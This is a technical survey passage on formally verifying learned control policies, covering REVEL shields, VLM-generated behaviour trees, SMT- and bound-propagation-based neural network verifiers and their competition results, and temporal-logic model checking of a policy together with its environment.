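VIPER checks a policy only after training has ended, which is too late for a robot that could crash while it learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, describe REVEL, which keeps every intermediate policy safe as well. Verifying the network after each update would take too long. The best tools they tried could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. REVEL therefore attaches to the network f a symbolic policy g, which serves as a shield, and a set of states φ. The combined policy is

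h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in state s in the worst case. The set φ has to contain every initial state and no unsafe state, and the symbolic policy (the shield) must never lead out of it. If a is the network's action and every state in P#(s, a) is in φ, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the shield's action. Both keep the agent in φ, so the combined policy is safe whatever the network has learned.

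Training starts with a safe, hand-written symbolic policy and repeats three operations. *Lifting* trains a network to imitate the current symbolic policy and joins the two in the form above. *Updating* improves the network with ordinary reinforcement learning. This cannot make the combined policy unsafe, because it leaves g and φ unchanged. *Projecting* replaces g with a new symbolic policy that imitates the updated combined policy as closely as possible, and computes a new φ for it.

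Projection is the difficult operation, because the new symbolic policy must both imitate the network and be provably safe. Anderson and colleagues use piecewise linear policies, which divide the state space into regions and apply one linear formula in each. The algorithm splits a region in two and adjusts the formula for each half in small steps towards the network's behaviour. Before each step, it computes a range of coefficients within which every formula is safe, and if the step takes the coefficients outside this range, it moves them back in. It keeps the split if the resulting policy is closer to the network than the best one so far.

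Anderson and colleagues verify REVEL's policies with abstract interpretation, which resembles bound propagation. It computes a box that contains every state the system could reach and checks that the box contains no unsafe state. They prove only that particular policies are safe in a particular environment model, and the proofs in their experiments cover a fixed number of time steps. Acharya and colleagues write that REVEL was formally verified with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people, and that the Coq proof rules out runtime errors. Anderson and colleagues do not mention Coq, and they leave their own software unverified.

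### REVEL's results

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. Four involve driving to a destination within a speed limit, and three involve steering around an obstacle. The others are swinging up a pendulum, rocking an underpowered car up a hill and following another car with adaptive cruise control. They compared REVEL with two algorithms that offer no worst-case guarantee. The first, DDPG, is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to which they added a reward penalty for safety violations. The second, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit.

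Both DDPG and CPO violated the safety property during training in eight of the ten tasks. In cruise control, CPO averaged 673 violations per run and DDPG averaged four, and the final policies of both crashed into the car ahead. REVEL's policy closed the gap and slowed down in time. REVEL performed better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two, and it matched or beat DDPG on seven. In these tasks, the safety guarantee usually didn't reduce performance much.

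However, Anderson and colleagues gave REVEL a handwritten worst-case model of each environment and an initial safe policy, which the other two methods lacked. CPO has to learn what is unsafe from violations, and it permits some by design, although the researchers reduced its tolerance from 25 to 1. The comparison therefore measures the value of a good environment model as well as the algorithm.

A fairer test of the algorithm compares REVEL with a version that has the same knowledge but never updates its first shield. The full version did better on four of the ten tasks, and by a wide margin on two of them. A fixed shield has to be cautious everywhere. When it intervenes, the network's choice has no effect, so the network learns nothing from that step. Anderson and colleagues' bound on lost performance accordingly grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

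On eight of the tasks, computing new shields took an average of 87 per cent of REVEL's training time. In the two-dimensional driving task with noise, it took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. In cruise control, where the safety property is simple, it took less than a minute. The states in these tasks consist of a few numbers, such as positions and speeds. Anderson and colleagues list reducing the computation needed for repeated verification as a direction for future work.

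### Behaviour trees written by a vision-language model

Large pretrained models can now generate a symbolic policy directly from a request. A checker then has to examine only the finished policy, not the model that generated it, which may have billions of parameters.

Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, trained a model to write behaviour trees for robot arms. The leaves of a behaviour tree are actions, such as closing the gripper, and conditions, such as whether the gripper holds an object. A signal travels from the root through the tree at regular intervals, and each node it reaches reports success, failure or running. A *sequence* node runs its children in order until one fails. A *selector* node tries them in order until one succeeds. A *parallel* node runs several at once. The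 possible behaviours follow from these few rules, which should make behaviour trees well suited to model checking.

The researchers generated 10,000 simulated scenes of coloured blocks on a table. Google's large model Gemini 3 Flash wrote an instruction and a matching tree for each scene. The researchers then trained Pixtral-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on these examples. The trained model receives a camera image, an instruction, the available commands and a list of object labels. A separate system supplies the objects' positions.

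The trained model then wrote trees for 20 new requests with photographs of real scenes, and all 20 trees completed the task. With so few requests, the true success rate could be as low as about 83 per cent. Training on 2,000 examples instead of 10,000 reduced the success rate to 10 per cent. The trees also worked on two robot arms for every tested instruction that resembled the training data.

Software checked that each tree followed the required format, but people had to check by hand whether it would do what the instruction asked. Adami and colleagues call this the "Verification Gap", and suggest that checks based on temporal logic could eventually replace the manual ones. Their own failure cases show why checking the format is not enough:

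- Asked to swap two cylinders, the model wrote a tree that puts one cylinder where the other still stands. It had a temporary position available but did not use it.
- Given a suction gripper instead of one with fingers, it used the new command names correctly but switched on the suction while the arm was still in its home position, before touching anything.
- Asked to move objects that were not on the table, it invented labels for them and wrote a tree as if they existed.

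All three trees were well formed. A model checker could have rejected the first if someone had specified where each cylinder should end up, and the second if someone had specified that suction may start only after contact.

Adami and colleagues argue that the third failure is harmless, because the condition that the gripper is at the invented object's position will fail and stop the tree. Their design makes this doubtful. For each movement, a parallel node runs that condition and the movement command together. The condition is also false at the start of every normal movement, because the arm hasn't arrived yet, but the arm still moves. The robot would therefore stop only if the movement command itself rejects the unknown label. That depends on the robot's software, so a proof about the tree would have to state the rejection as an assumption.

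### A learned verifier for rules in plain language

Writing a formal specification for each rule takes expertise that many robot users lack. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this step with a system that judges whether a plan complies with a rule written in ordinary English.

A language model first writes a plan as a short program of robot commands. A second language model, the interpreter, judges whether the plan complies with a given rule and explains its judgment. The interpreter is sometimes wrong, and RepV is designed to predict when. For training, Yang and colleagues used 400 plans and 15 rules, and also wrote each rule in temporal logic. For example, "Yield to pedestrians" became a formula requiring that whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it sends no movement command at the next step. They converted each plan into an automaton and used the model checker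 NuSMV to determine whether the plan actually complied.

They then trained a small network with 197,000 parameters to turn each plan and explanation into a point in a ten-dimensional space. The points form two clusters, one where the interpreter agreed with the model checker and one where it disagreed. For a new plan, RepV accepts the interpreter's verdict if the point falls on the "agree" side of a boundary, and reverses it otherwise. Yang and colleagues call the two sides "safe" and "unsafe", which is confusing because a plan that breaks the rule counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly labels it a violation.

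In one example, the interpreter classified a plan for crossing a junction as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV reversed this classification, giving a 97.1 per cent probability that the plan followed the rule. NuSMV confirmed that the plan complied.

Yang and colleagues tested RepV on four robots, with 200 combinations of plan and rule for each. It was correct in at least 95 per cent of cases for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, which shared the same tasks and commands, and in at least 90 per cent for a walking robot and a drone. These figures don't show how often RepV accepted a plan that breaks the rule, which a sound verifier never does.

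RepV estimates its "probabilistic guarantee" from 400 further plans with known answers, measuring how far each lies from the centre of its cluster. If a new point lies at distance d from the nearest centre, the guarantee is the share of examples within distance d that belong to that cluster. The estimate requires the new plan to come from the same distribution as the examples, which is hard to ensure for a different robot with different rules. Yang and colleagues reply that the points for the new robots were distributed almost like those for the old ones. The share is also an average over all the examples closer to the centre, where errors are probably rarer, so it may be too high for a point near the boundary. The point in the junction example was 1.10 from one centre and 1.25 from the other, almost midway, and still received a guarantee of 97.1 per cent.

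RepV saves the work of writing specifications, but it is slower than the model checker NuSMV. RepV took 2.5 seconds per plan on average because it has to query a language model, while NuSMV took less than 0.1 seconds. Where a formal rule already exists, NuSMV is also more reliable. RepV makes more sense as a first filter for rules that nobody has formalised, or as a source of feedback for training. Yang and colleagues used it to select training examples for the planner, which then complied with the rules 10 to 20 per cent more often than after ordinary training.

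### Which policy the proof covers

A proof about the extracted tree proves nothing about the network. In the simplified Pong experiment, the tree lost a game that the network did not lose, so extraction had introduced a new fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

Supporters can reply that the tree is the policy that runs. Once it replaces the network, the network's own faults can't cause an accident, and the solver has checked the tree for any faults, copied or new, that would violate the stated property. The network only provided training examples, and a proof about the tree holds even if some of those examples were wrong.

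Proving properties of a tree extracted from a network is enough only if the tree is deployed in the network's place. Acharya and colleagues describe VIPER as a method for verifying deep reinforcement learning policies, and write that the extracted model can be used to analyse the original policy's correctness and robustness. Relying on that analysis would be a mistake if the network stayed in use, because a tree can match the network in 99 per cent of states and differ in the few where a collision is possible.

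The deployed system may also contain other networks. The tree for Atari Pong needs the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, which another component has to extract from the screen. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent work on readable policies for games assumes a deep-learning system that finds the objects in each image. A proof about the tree takes that system's output as given, so errors in the output can still cause a failure. Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to require symbolic inputs for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs an environment model expressed in such symbols anyway.

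REVEL answers the objection differently, because its final policy still contains the network. Its proof holds for any network, as long as the agent checks each action against φ before taking it, so REVEL is partly a method for guarding a system at run time. It preserves more of the network's performance than a tree might, but the worst-case model must be correct and fast enough to consult at every step.

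### The cost in performance

On Bastani and colleagues' three smallest tasks, the tree matched the network's reward. On half-cheetah, it earned about 4 per cent less and needed 9,757 nodes. The tree sizes for Atari Pong suggest that the last improvements in score require the most additional nodes. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 points, while one that scored 21 needed 769 nodes.

Some of this growth may come from VIPER rather than from the tasks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* criticizes deep trees because people can't work through them themselves, even though anyone can look up the tests that led to a decision. A solver can work through a deep tree, but Bastani and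 colleagues repaired their 31-node tree after examining a counterexample by hand, which would probably be harder with 9,757 nodes.

Tree size also affects proofs over many steps. The simplified Pong tree has 16 leaves, so a 40-step game could in principle pass through 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves. Z3 needed only a few seconds, presumably because it could rule out most of them together. Bastani and colleagues did not attempt a proof for the half-cheetah tree, which has 4,879 leaves and controls a runner whose physics is far more complicated than a bouncing ball's. For Atari Pong, they proved properties of single decisions only, but this was because they lacked an environment model, not because of the tree's size.

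The behaviour trees of Adami and colleagues stay small on real robots, averaging about 30 nodes per task, because each leaf stands for a complete skill. The command to move the arm to a position hides the joint-angle calculations and motor control, whereas the half-cheetah tree has to produce the joint commands itself. Larger skills make the symbolic policy easier to verify but leave more of the system outside the proof.

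The failures in that study also differ from the loss of reward on half-cheetah. A short behaviour tree for swapping two cylinders exists, but the model didn't write it. More varied training examples or a stronger model could fix this without making the trees harder to check. By contrast, there may be no small tree for a policy that has to coordinate many joints at once.

Manganaris and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" as a general reason to expect larger losses on harder tasks. The lesson is that methods which scale with data and computing power tend to outperform those that build in human knowledge. Veronese and colleagues take a similarly cautious approach with their gridworld agent, whose learned rules only guide the network. The network makes the final decision, so a proof about the rules would not cover the agent's behaviour.

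## Extending SMT solving to the neural network itself

A proof about an extracted tree is of little use if the network stays in the system, and sometimes it has to stay. On half-cheetah, even a very large tree earned less reward than the network, and nobody has a small tree that can find cars in a camera image. In such cases engineers need to verify the network itself, which also avoids the question of whether a tree copies it faithfully.

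The main objection to verifying the neural network itself is the amount of computation required, which is why Anderson and colleagues verified only the symbolic part of REVEL in 2020. Verifiers have become much faster since then. Like SMT solvers, the fastest ones split a problem into cases and try to rule out many cases at once.

### How an SMT solver works

SMT-LIB, the language that Acharya and colleagues wanted to expand, standardises the input to SMT solvers. It fixes the syntax of formulas and the meaning of the symbols in each *theory*, such as arithmetic on real numbers or fixed-width integers. It also defines commands for declaring variables, asserting formulas and checking whether all the assertions can be true together. The solver returns "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". If the assertions describe a violation of a property, "unsat" means the property holds.

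The solver alternates between a Boolean search, which handles "and", "or" and "not", and a theory solver, which handles the arithmetic. Suppose an engineer asserts that a car's speed v is at most 20, that its distance d from an obstacle is at least 15, and that either v ≥ 25 or d ≤ 10. The Boolean search treats each inequality as a statement that is true or false, and first tries v ≥ 25. The theory solver finds that this contradicts v ≤ 20. The search records the conflict as a new *clause*, a rule that the two statements can't both be true, and never tries that pair again. It then tries the only remaining option, d ≤ 10, which contradicts d ≥ 15, so the solver returns "unsat".

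Neural networks add a very large number of such choices. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For each ReLU, either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z < 0 and the output is 0. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n undecided ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is over a billion for n = 30 and about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

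### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017, Katz and co-authors introduced Reluplex, which makes ReLU part of the theory instead of leaving it to the Boolean search. Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, whose values may at first violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time while keeping the linear constraints satisfied. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if that ReLU repeatedly needs repair.

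Katz and co-authors tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks approximate a large table of scores that engineers had computed from a Markov decision process, so they are policies even though they were not trained by trial and error. Researchers still use the resulting benchmark, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

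One of the ten properties requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and co-authors proved several properties and found counterexamples to others. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. In 2025, three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Better hardware explains some of this improvement, but probably not most of it.

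Reluplex's successor, Marabou, is also an SMT-based verifier, and Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete. Both tools still take exponential time in the worst case. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why by turning logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network has an unsafe input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such formula, which no known algorithm can achieve.

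### A small example of splitting and bounding

Suppose we want to prove that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Interval bounds, the simplest kind of bound propagation, handle each ReLU separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which leaves the property undecided. The true maximum is 1 because the two terms are never both positive, but the intervals don't capture that both terms depend on the same x.

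Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem. If x ≥ 0, the second term is zero and y = x. If x ≤ 0, the first term is zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Linear bound propagation can prove it without splitting. Instead of a range of numbers, it computes straight lines above and below each ReLU. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

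αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, the upper lines for the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the sum is 1. Unlike the intervals, the lines preserve the connection between the two terms.

Often the lines aren't tight enough either. Consider

w = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the same range of x, with the property w ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Interval bounds give w ≤ 1. Linear bounds depend on the slope α of the line below the second ReLU, and the best choice, α = 0.25, gives w ≤ 0.75. This is better but still not a proof. If the verifier now splits at x = 0, the negative half gives w = 0. On the positive half the first ReLU is simply x, and α = 0.5 gives w ≤ 0.5. Both halves satisfy the property.

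This procedure is branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on each part. It doesn't need to examine all 2ⁿ combinations if the bounds settle most parts early. If a network has 30 undecided ReLUs and a bound settles a part with five of them fixed, that one calculation covers 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. But in the worst case, the bounds settle nothing until almost every ReLU is fixed.

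### Two ways of improving the search

α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so poor optimisation makes the result less precise but not wrong.

The β in its name refers to how it handles splits inside the network. Splitting a ReLU in the small example halved the range of x, but in a deep network, requiring a neuron's input z to be at least 0 selects an irregular set of images that no simple range describes. α,β-CROWN therefore adds a term βz, with β ≥ 0, to the quantity it is bounding from above. The term is never negative where the requirement holds, so the upper bound remains correct. Where the requirement fails, a positive β makes the term negative,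 which reduces the influence of images that the split has excluded. The verifier can then keep using its fast linear bounds. For small networks, it can also pass the problem to an exact optimisation program.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is closer to a conventional SMT solver. Its Boolean search decides which ReLUs are active (z ≥ 0) and which are inactive, and its theory solver computes bounds for the network under those decisions. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, NeuralSAT learns a clause from the conflict, as in the example with the car's speed. Suppose it learns that no counterexample can have neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. In a network with 30 undecided ReLUs, this clause removes a quarter of all combinations, wherever they occur in the search. Plain branch and bound might have to rule out the same pair in many branches.

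Clause learning has not made NeuralSAT the strongest verifier, and it also depends on good bounds. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. So progress since Reluplex seems to owe more to fast approximate bounds than to SMT's logical reasoning. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks without tuning, which is a practical advantage.

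### Results of the verification competition

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each benchmark is a set of related *instances*, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours, and all teams use cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and an undecided instance earns nothing. The tool with the most points on a benchmark receives a score of 100 for it, and the others are scored in proportion.

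The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430.2, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular instances, or 95 per cent. But that includes all 1,080 instances concerning sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and it solved 92 per cent of the rest.

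*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, seven of which had been in the extended track a year earlier. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months, using an AI coding assistant to write the code.

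Many of the instances are easy. The entry SuperSimple, which searches briefly for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, solved 1,551 instances, or 46 per cent. One 2026 benchmark is harder. Its image classifiers were trained to be easy to verify, but its designer deliberately included properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 instances.

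The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 benchmarks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 129 of 200 |
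| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advisory in specified encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Certificate keeps the system in safe states | 12 of 12 |
| Drone controller | 275 | Controller stabilises a simulated drone | 80 of 80 |

A network's parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network, where some properties allow only a single pixel to change, but only just over three-fifths of the instances for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Part of this contrast arises because the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify, as do the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks.

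### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and may contain mistakes. In 2025, one benchmark consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples common search methods would probably miss. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proven and CORA reported 18. The scoring gave both tools points for these false proofs. Kaulen and colleagues write that such reports probably indicate bugs.

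Rounding caused another problem. Verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round after every calculation, and different hardware can round differently. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN submitted counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219, so both tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 properties. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, NNV received 19 penalties and its benchmark score fell from 100 to zero. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

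Under the stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if its input meets the specification exactly and the organisers' reference software also produces a violation, with no tolerance. Counterexamples that narrowly miss this standard still earn points but do not count against other tools. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties under these rules, α,β-CROWN received one and Vibecheck none. Some penalties may be for missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

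Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple way to check a claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs along with their verdicts. If a small, separate program could check these proofs, users would no longer have to trust a large verifier. Until then, saying that a verifier's method is sound is safer than assuming that its software is sound too.

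### Finding all the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample shows that a policy can fail but not how often or where. Some tools therefore compute the complete set of unsafe inputs,

Γ = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}

where f, X and Y are again the policy, the inputs and the unsafe outputs. Engineers can use this set to collect more training data where the policy fails, or to estimate how serious the remaining risk is. Computing it exactly is harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues classify the problem as #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

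The reported results cover four small policies. One, VCAS, advises an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The others balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, and steer one aircraft into formation with another (Dubin's rejoin). For VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe set. PREMAP, which approximates the set using linear bounds, covered 90.8 per cent of it in 12.8 seconds. Two probabilistic methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, were even faster.

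| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP gained its speed by giving up completeness. It misses between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe inputs, but its error is zero, so every input it reports is unsafe. The two probabilistic methods also give up soundness, because they rely partly on random samples, and their error was at most 0.5 per cent. If 3,000 random points in a region are all unsafe, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of the region is safe, but cannot be sure that none of it is.

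Three-quarters of the unsafe set may be enough for engineers to find places to retrain the policy, but a shield that blocked only those inputs would be dangerous because the policy would still receive the remaining quarter. A shield needs an approximation that contains every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones. Methods for computing such approximations exist, but Marzari and colleagues find that they don't scale well to large policies.

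On the simpler question of whether a policy can fail at all, the compared tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu but differed on the other policies. As the number of properties grew, verifiers using bound propagation began to outperform exact solvers. All these policies were fully connected ReLU networks with a few discrete actions, and the tests covered only noise in the sensor readings.

### What neurosymbolic agents still need

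General SMT solvers can combine arithmetic with program variables, arrays and logical quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). Network verifiers became fast by giving up much of this generality, but verifying a neurosymbolic agent requires some of it.

**Attention and softmax.** A transformer multiplies computed values together, and softmax involves exponentials and division, so splitting each operation into two cases no longer makes the network linear. α,β-CROWN can instead divide an operation's range into smaller pieces and draw lines above and below the curve on each piece. This worked for many instances with the transformers in the table, but those had only two or three layers and used a simpler replacement for one standard operation. A language model has far more layers and receives inputs of varying length.

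An agent such as DeepSynth gives its network a discrete program state, the current state of an automaton, as an extra input. If the automaton has ten states, a verifier can check the network ten times, once for each state. This stops being practical when a program has many variables, or when one network's output determines which network runs next. The second problem arose in a competition benchmark for database software. The original system used a tree of small networks with a switch that chose between them, and the verification tools could not handle the switch conveniently. The benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace the tree, so the tools in the competition verified that network instead of the original system.

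ACAS Xu also uses switching. Each of its 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude. The proofs cover each network separately, but not a sequence of advisories from several networks.

A detector usually outputs the probability that a car is ahead, and the symbolic component may combine several such probabilities, so verification requires bounds that pass through the logic as well as the network. When some failures are unavoidable, an engineer may also want to prove that they are rare. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, which adds sampling to linear bounds to put an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe action within a region. The result holds only at a given confidence level, so it is weaker than an ordinary proof.

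A property such as "the car always stops before the obstacle" involves many decisions and the physics between them. None of the methods in this section handles "always" or "eventually" directly, although engineers can sometimes build the physics into the network they verify. The drone benchmark does this with a second small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the proof depends on how well that network imitates the real drone.

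The competition's language for properties, VNN-LIB, was the field's first common language. It began as a subset of SMT-LIB, whereas Acharya and colleagues had called for an expansion of SMT-LIB. VNN-LIB lacked a precise syntax, so tools disagreed about which files were valid. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also could not express properties that involve several networks or several uses of the same one. Designers worked around such limits by changing the networks. For a benchmark on electrical power, they added the equations for the grid's physical constraints to the network because the format had no sines or cosines.

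Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and several networks. Every regular benchmark that year came in both versions. An engineer could use the new version to directly state the rule for the car with two networks: for every image in a set, if the detector reports a hazard, the selector chooses "brake". Ladner and colleagues do not list probabilities, program state or operators for time among the additions.

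A richer language may encourage people to build tools for these properties, though it doesn't make the properties easier to prove. PyRAT's developers, for example, extended their tool to handle the new relations between networks. Three benchmarks in the 2026 extended track test such features on variants of ACAS Xu and on adaptive cruise control. Only six of the 13 tools appear in that track's ranking.

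### Robustness proofs and safety proofs

By size alone, verifiers seem to have caught up with some of the models described earlier. VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, is larger than the KataGo network of May 2023, whose main blocks contain about 111 million weights. The model that writes behaviour trees for Adami and colleagues has 12 billion parameters, almost 90 times as many as VGGNet16. Most policies in neurosymbolic research are much smaller than any of these models, and current tools could easily verify many of them if size were the only obstacle.

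But the proofs for VGGNet16 concern robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. If the original label is wrong, the proof guarantees that the network is wrong on all the nearby images too. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent while its ring was about to be captured. A proof that this estimate was stable would have shown that the network made the same mistake in similar positions. It is also unclear what a small change would be in Go, where a point is either empty or has a stone on it.

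A safety proof starts by specifying what must not happen. The ACAS Xu property about an approaching aircraft forbids a particular advisory across a range of distances, angles and speeds, whatever the network would normally choose. Marzari and colleagues point out that the two kinds of proof can coincide for a single decision. If a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and correctly turns left, proving that it still turns left under any sensor noise within the stated limits also proves that it doesn't drive forward. This requires someone to know that turning left is safe there, and the proof covers only sensor readings close to that situation.

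Safety properties also require inputs with a known meaning. An engineer can write "another aircraft is directly ahead" as a range of angles, but has no comparable formula for all camera images that contain a stopped car. This is probably one reason the benchmarks with the largest networks test robustness, while those with explicit rules about aircraft and control systems use small networks. In the table, the largest network with a safety property has about 13,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth the size of VGGNet16.

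## Model checking the policy together with its environment

Like the speeding car described earlier, an agent can fail even if each decision looks sensible on its own. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes ends up in a busy doorway. Backing out carries a 20 per cent chance of a collision, while waiting carries a 1 per cent chance in the next second. A check of single decisions would favour waiting. But if the robot always waits, it stays in the doorway and somebody is certain to run into it eventually.

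Closed-loop verification with a model checker can detect this. The main obstacle is the number of states.

### Turning a requirement about time into an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" means that p holds at the next step, "eventually p" that it holds now or later, and "always p" that it holds from now on. "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot with four requirements:

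- always eventually in office 1
- always eventually in office 2
- always (conference room busy ⇒ robot not in it)
- eventually in the break room

"Always eventually" means infinitely often, because at every moment another visit still lies ahead.

A model checker translates such a formula into an automaton, which changes state at each step according to which facts are true. The automaton for the two offices has three states and cycles through them as the robot visits one office and then the other. The robot meets these two requirements if the automaton passes through its accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the conference-room rule needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", and stays in "violated" once it gets there.

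The checker then combines the automaton with the environment model in a *product*, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. If an action takes the environment from s to s′ with probability p, it takes the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's state after reading the facts true in s′. The pair contains all the history the formula depends on. To find out whether the robot can break the conference-room rule, the checker only has to look for a reachable pair in which q is "violated". DeepSynth uses a similar construction to give its network the history required for learning.

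The product can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of automaton states, and the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Marzari and colleagues conclude that formal verification of this kind becomes intractable for long horizons or states with many dimensions.

When the environment involves chance, "never" is often too strict. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) therefore attaches a probability to a temporal property:

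P≤0.03(eventually crash)

This formula requires the probability of a crash to be at most 3 per cent. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm, a model checker that can check whether such a formula holds or compute the probability.

### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

In a Markov decision process, the probability of a crash depends on what the agent does. Once a policy π fixes the action in every state, only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

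P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

Let s₀ be the corridor and s₁ the doorway. From s₀, the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and ends up in the doorway with probability 0.1. Its policy is to back out of the doorway, which leads to a crash with probability 0.2 and back to s₀ with probability 0.8. If x is the probability of ever crashing from s₀ and y the probability from s₁, then

x = 0.1y

y = 0.2 + 0.8x

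Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.02 + 0.08x, so x = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2 per cent. From the doorway, the probability of a crash is about 21.7 per cent. Looking only two steps ahead from s₀ gives 2 per cent, because it leaves out crashes on later visits to the doorway.

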